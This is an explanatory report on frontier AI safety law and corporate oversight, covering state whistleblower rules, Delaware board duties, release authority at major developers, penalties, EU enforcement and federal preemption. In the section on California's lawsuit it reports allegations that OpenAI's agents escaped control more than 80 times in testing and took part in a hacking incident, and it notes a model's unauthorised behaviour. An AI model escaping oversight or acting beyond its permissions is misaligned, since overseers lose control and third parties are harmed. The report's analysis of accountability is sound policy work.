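New York dropped the whistleblower section when it rewrote the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still applies, and since 2022 it has covered former employees and some individual contractors as well as current staff. An outside red-teamer may therefore have more protection in New York than in California, even though California has AI whistleblower rules and New York does not.

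| | California | Illinois, from 2027 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can safely report a breach of the AI law to officials | Any employee | Any employee | Any employee, and some contractors |
| Who can safely report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | Any employee | Any employee, and some contractors |
| Anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Not required |
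| Special burden of proof in the AI law | Yes | No | No |

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, described a duty to make sure that information about the company's legal compliance reaches the board. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach this **duty of oversight** if they don't try to set up a reporting system, or set one up and knowingly ignore it.

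*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best example of a missing oversight system. Blue Bell Creameries made almost only ice cream. In 2015, listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder then sued the directors on the company's behalf, using the board's minutes as evidence. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers had to report problems to it. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard about them.

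Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed. It held that routine compliance by managers was no substitute for a system that informed the board, especially when food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

In the Boeing case of 2021, shareholders alleged that the board had failed in both ways. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors didn't discuss it regularly, and that employees had no way to get safety complaints to the board. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and didn't investigate whether the aircraft was safe. The Court of Chancery allowed the claims against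 the directors to proceed. Boeing's insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to appoint a director with relevant safety experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

In January 2023, the court in a case about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for warning signs within their own areas and report them upwards. On this reasoning, an AI company's head of safety could be liable for hiding evidence that a model was dangerous. A head of sales usually wouldn't be liable for failing to report the danger unless the warning was impossible to miss.

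Shareholders rarely win such cases. *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, so carelessness isn't enough. The rulings on Blue Bell and Boeing decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach. The McDonald's case ended in March 2023, when the court found that the directors had responded to the warnings and that shareholders had no good reason to sue Fairhurst without first asking the board to do so. A 2025 Delaware law has since made evidence harder to get by mostly limiting shareholders who want to inspect a company's records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

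### Applying the duty to an AI developer

Safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as it was to Blue Bell. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models, and a disaster caused by a model could destroy either company, so their directors should discuss safety at board meetings.

State frontier laws may also strengthen a shareholder's case. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board's attention to cybersecurity looked poor, but the shareholders hadn't shown bad faith. The court also doubted whether directors could be liable for neglecting a business risk when the company had broken no law. A large developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework violates SB 53, so directors who knowingly allowed the release would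 be in a weaker position than the SolarWinds directors were.

The quarterly employee reports could also show what the directors had been told. If the directors receive a report in June that nobody has tested the new model's safeguards, they can't easily claim in September that they didn't know. A well-advised board will discuss each serious report and record its decision.

Directors' duty of oversight has limits that better evidence wouldn't remove. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any compensation goes to the company, and the victims of a disaster would have to bring their own claims. Courts also ask whether directors made a good-faith effort to stay informed, and rarely whether they decided wisely. A board could hear an accurate account of a serious risk, discuss it, approve the release and still meet its duty, provided the release was lawful. Until a company sells shares to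 the public, its shareholders are mostly investors and staff who have little wish to sue. Anthropic plans to go public, which would create many more potential plaintiffs.

Directors' duties depend on where a company is incorporated, so the Delaware rules don't bind every developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and Mistral AI in France. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets public companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

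### Who can stop a release, and who can remove them

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has explicit power to demand safeguards and halt a release, even one that the company's own rules would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

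The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. Every other Foundation director, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, initially sat on both boards. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who weren't also company directors. The Foundation's board appoints the committee's members, so the committee's independence depends on a board whose members may nearly all be company directors too.

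Executives can also hold back a model themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont's account doesn't mention the committee, so the episode is better evidence of caution among staff and executives than of board oversight.

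**Anthropic** separates control of the board from most other shareholder power. Citing the company's filing to go public, Fortune reported in October 2026 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They lose it if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the holding company.

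The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but required them to inform the board and the Trust. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This process is slow if the release is only days away, but the power to replace directors also gives the trustees influence over who becomes chief executive. The Trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it, so its strength also depends on who must agree to an amendment.

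**Google DeepMind** relies on internal councils. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level can be generally released only after a "corporate governance body" has judged its safety case adequate. The framework named several councils that might review such models, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. These are management bodies, so their members would have to block a launch by their own employer. Alphabet's board has authority over them, but the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes that elect the board.

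Under **Microsoft's** Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or people they appoint, decide whether a high-risk model can be deployed. The chief executive can replace those officers. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its ordinary investors can vote out the board, though they would probably do so over profits sooner than over safety.

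| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The company's board can remove the chief executive; the Foundation's board chooses the committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive; the board | The board can remove the chief executive; the Trust elects most of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils; senior executives | Alphabet's management, under a board that the founders' votes largely control |
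| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance | The chief executive, under a board that ordinary shareholders elect |

### Does board oversight lower the risk?

The case for board oversight is that directors can stop a dangerous project when executives are too committed to it. This works only if the directors are informed, competent, independent and able to halt the project. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, and the four were unrelated, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

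A board can't supervise a major product if it has to learn about it from social media. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, then a director, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of that review but not a full report. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation, that the review looked only at narrow claims of possible crimes and was "mostly fake".

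Directors also depend on the staff who assess the risks. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a board needs to know about such a change, because a reorganisation can alter what information reaches directors even if nobody means to hide anything.

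David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care. A director could read all 12 reports carefully and miss this problem, because each report covers one model and Robinson's complaint was about the pace of the whole series. Boards need information about workloads, deadlines and staff morale as well as test results, and the Code's anonymous surveys would supply some of it.

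Directors need to be competent enough to tell a good answer from an evasive one, though they can hire advisers and needn't understand every test. OpenAI's committee has an expert chair, but none of the state laws requires even that.

Expertise helps less when the experts themselves don't know how to control the risk. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger was not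 announcing an official company position, but if his reply was accurate, even a competent board would find that nobody could answer its most important question, which is how to control the risk. The board could still decide whether to go on without an answer, but technical knowledge alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

The directors who dismissed Altman included outsiders who held no shares in the company. They were independent in the usual sense, but this didn't give them enough support to prevail. Most employees did have a financial stake, and a planned sale of staff shares was at risk. Anthropic's trustees are independent in a similar way because they can't directly hold its stock, but they may still come to share the founders' belief that a careful company must stay at the frontier. Rules about share ownership don't test that belief, which was the subject of Coxon's complaint.

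Directors of an AI company can legally halt a project, but since 2023 they have had reason to doubt that such a decision would stand if staff and investors revolted. That year, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

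Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. And the committee's power to halt a release now rests on conditions that OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general, so employees couldn't remove it just by threatening to resign. Employees also don't always push for faster releases. Their concerns led to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, and many of them might support a board that wanted to stop a dangerous model.

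Robinson doubted that stopping individual releases would be enough. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted rigour like that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Its pauses in August and September partly support that reply, but both followed an incident or a warning, which is the pattern Robinson criticised. A committee that reviews finished models would have to start reviewing the training schedule to change that pattern.

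The channel for employee reports probably wouldn't have helped either man much. Robinson's job may have made him a covered employee, but a magazine essay isn't a protected report. Coxon trained models, so he may not have met the definition of a covered employee, and he was objecting to a strategy that the directors already knew about. An anonymous channel works best for facts that managers have kept from the board, such as a skipped test or a disabled monitor. An employee can also use it to object to the board's own decisions, but the directors don't have to change them.

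## Penalties, enforcement and evidence of compliance

None of the frontier AI laws requires a board to act on an employee's warning. A company risks a penalty only if it breaches a legal duty or a commitment in its own framework and a regulator takes action. The regulators and their maximum fines differ widely.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | EU, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
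| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can face it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of a general-purpose model |

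California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, penalises a company for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The New York State Senate text penalises the same four breaches. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois also penalises a large developer that doesn't get its yearly audit.

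These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties do. If a company with $400 million in revenue lost control of a model, a technician died, and the company never told the state, it would violate SB 53 but face no penalty under the statute. Large developers must keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but the statute doesn't clearly penalise them for destroying it.

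An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The final ceiling applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts. Suppose a framework promises a weekly check of the monitoring system, and the company misses 50 checks in a year. If that is one violation, the most California can recover is $1 million. If it is 50, the maximum is $50 million, and in New York it could be

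$1 million + 49 × $3 million = $148 million.

Both statutes tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but neither explains how to count violations.

### The size of the fines

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about 23. The European maximum is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue, so a company that took in $68 billion a year could be fined just over $2 billion.

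Penalty amounts matter most when a commitment becomes expensive to keep. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test that would delay a release by two weeks, and each week of delay would reduce profit by $100 million. Skipping the test would save the company $200 million, so a $1 million penalty wouldn't change its decision even if it were certain to pay. A $2 billion fine would outweigh the savings if the chance of paying it exceeded 10%.

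Raising the state penalties would give companies more reason to promise less in their frameworks. Larger fines would therefore work better if the state also wrote minimum standards.

### The AI Office's first steps

The European duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to it. Under Article 93, it can order a company to correct a problem, and in serious cases to restrict a model or take it off the market. Article 101 allows fines. The office can evaluate a model before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

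A company can also be fined for giving incorrect information or refusing access to its model. Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own testing, so without this penalty a company might do better by withholding records than by revealing a breach.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request is a way to gather evidence and doesn't mean the office has found a breach. The office doesn't appear to have announced any fine against a model provider by early December.

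The office also relies on outsiders to report problems. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within its jurisdiction. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and people who work with providers can use the confidential whistleblower tool. These channels could have helped with the Hugging Face attack in July. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, 高 writes.

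The rules for imposing fines are still in draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the EU's AI Office would normally have five years to fine a company, but that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. If a company breached the Act in September 2026 and the office took one of those steps in August 2030, the office would have until August 2035 to impose a fine. A further step in 2034 could extend the deadline only to September 2036, if the ten years run from the breach. This allows time for complicated investigations, but a fine in 2036 would do little to change how a company tests models in 2027.

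### California's case against OpenAI

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI had led to no known case. But the state has used older laws to sue OpenAI over its safety practices.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission may also be investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to reports mentioned in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ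 subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The older laws give the state more options than SB 53, which provides only for a penalty in this situation. State officials had also already concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice. It can also impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which would be trivial for 80 incidents but enormous if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. In a public nuisance case, the court can order the defendant to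 remove a danger to the community. California has used that theory against makers of lead paint, but the state will have to persuade a court that it also applies to the testing of AI models.

The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. SB 53's rules on frameworks and misleading statements cover very similar conduct. If the state proves these facts, it may be able to use them in a later case under SB 53, provided the policies OpenAI broke were part of its framework. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under that law. This might give the state a way to pursue smaller developers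 too.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these events, since few could have injured anyone. The state seems to have learned the total only because it was investigating.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of those incidents. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI"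 over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

### Lawsuits, investors, customers and reputation

For a large developer, the lawsuits that could follow a breach may be a greater threat than the penalties in the frontier laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and describes the product liability claims as the most consequential. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI could be liable for a defective design even if it made no false statement. OpenAI also faces private lawsuits over delusions and suicides that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT.

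The frontier laws could help private plaintiffs indirectly. New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue over a breach, and only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties. But both laws leave other legal claims in place. Someone injured by a model could use the developer's framework as evidence of what the developer knew about the risk and which precautions it considered reasonable. A developer that skipped one of those precautions would have a harder time arguing that it had been careful.

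When a company sells shares to the public, securities law also lets investors sue if they lose money because of materially false statements, including statements about safety. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1 trillion would cost its shareholders $10 billion, or 10,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Anthropic, which has filed to go public, will therefore need to keep its framework, system cards and statements to investors consistent. Because investors would have to claim that the company misled them about a danger, a company that accurately disclosed a serious risk and took it anyway might owe them nothing.

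Customers can demand more than the law requires. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the developer promised in the contract to follow its own safety framework and to report incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover. If the developer broke that promise, the customer could end the contract or claim damages. Large customers have the bargaining power to do this, but they mostly want protection from outages, leaks and errors in their own business. They have less reason to pay to reduce the risk of a biological attack on other people.

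Reputation is the least predictable of these pressures. It matters most when customers and staff can easily move to a rival they consider safer. If every leading company has had similar incidents, as OpenAI's reply to California suggests, each may lose little business.

### What the ratings measure

Nonprofits and academics have tried to measure companies' safety practices, but their ratings rely largely on what the companies choose to publish. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk advocacy group. KQED reported in July 2026 that the latest edition covered nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds.

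For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on eight companies, using 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of eight outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, so a small difference between two companies may mean little.

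SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses a more detailed scoring system. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, or specified when it would pause development.

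The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI don't always rank companies in the same order. In July 2025, the institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher, at 22% to Google DeepMind's 20%. SaferAI rated only risk management, whereas the institute also considered matters such as present-day harms and how openly companies share information. Both rated Anthropic highest, although SaferAI's 35% sounds much worse than the institute's C+.

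*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR updated in December 2025, quotes 12 companies' policies side by side on subjects such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the conditions for halting development. Readers can easily see which commitments a company has left out, but METR doesn't score the policies, so readers have to judge for themselves how good the remaining commitments are.

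None of these studies tests whether a company has complied with SB 53 or the EU Code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises. It scored 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised measures, so those companies may have protected their weights well without disclosing it.

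Checking a system card against SB 53 has the opposite weakness, because a card could pass even if the company's only risk assessment had taken an afternoon. The statute requires seven basic details about a new model and, from a large developer, four summaries. A reader could confirm in an hour that all 11 are there, but would need test records, access logs and interviews with staff to find out whether the summaries were accurate. The Illinois audits should give outsiders some of this evidence from 2028, unless federal law overrides them first.

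### The federal challenge to state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where that happens. A president generally can't preempt state law by executive order alone, so President Donald Trump used an order of 11 December 2025 to try to pressure the states in other ways. He instructed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department formed it in January 2026. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order, despite what Levi and colleagues call "strong opposition" from the administration.

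Challengers could argue in court that state frontier AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. California can answer that in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The First Amendment may be a greater threat to disclosure laws, because it limits the government's power to compel speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. A developer might similarly object to publishing its opinions about catastrophic risk.

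xAI has already made related arguments against another Californian law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It claims that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation, according to LawAI, which thinks developers could raise similar arguments against other transparency laws. SB 53 is less exposed to the second claim because it lets companies redact trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their training-data summaries instead of suing.

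Congress could settle the matter more directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Newsweek reports would create a federal framework and preempt state and local laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years after enactment. The draft has no legal force, and nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it became law in March 2027, preemption would last until March 2030. It would begin about three months after New York's law took effect and before any company had to undergo an Illinois audit.

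The word "specifically" could matter a great deal. Laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every business, so California's case against OpenAI might survive even if SB 53 didn't. Companies could then face broad lawsuits after an incident but no longer have to follow the more specific state rules meant to prevent one.

### One national rule or several state ones

A single national rule would save companies from meeting different deadlines and audit requirements for the same model. No state can match the federal government's intelligence about foreign attackers or its expertise in nuclear and biological weapons. And when California regulates a model sold nationwide, it affects people in the other 49 states, who have no vote there.

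The cost of the differences between state laws is less clear. Levi and colleagues describe the laws as an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them "substantially harmonized". Either way, the extra audits and reports would cost a large developer little compared with training a model, so the present burden is a weak reason for preemption. The reason would be stronger if many more states wrote their own rules, or if a company couldn't comply with two states' rules at once.

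The best argument for state action is that Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. States can also learn from each other. A few years of reports from Illinois, for instance, would show whether its yearly audit was worth the cost. Bonta told Newsweek that states need to protect their residents and that California's proposed AB 1 was "vitally needed". He isn't neutral, since his office is sponsoring the bill, but three years is a long time to suspend state laws when companies release new models every few months.

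Whether preemption would make people safer depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with independent testing and large fines could do more than all three. One that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would remove the Illinois audit without replacing it. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state rule only once an equivalent federal duty was in force. Companies wouldn't have to file the same report several times, and Illinois could keep its audits until federal ones began.
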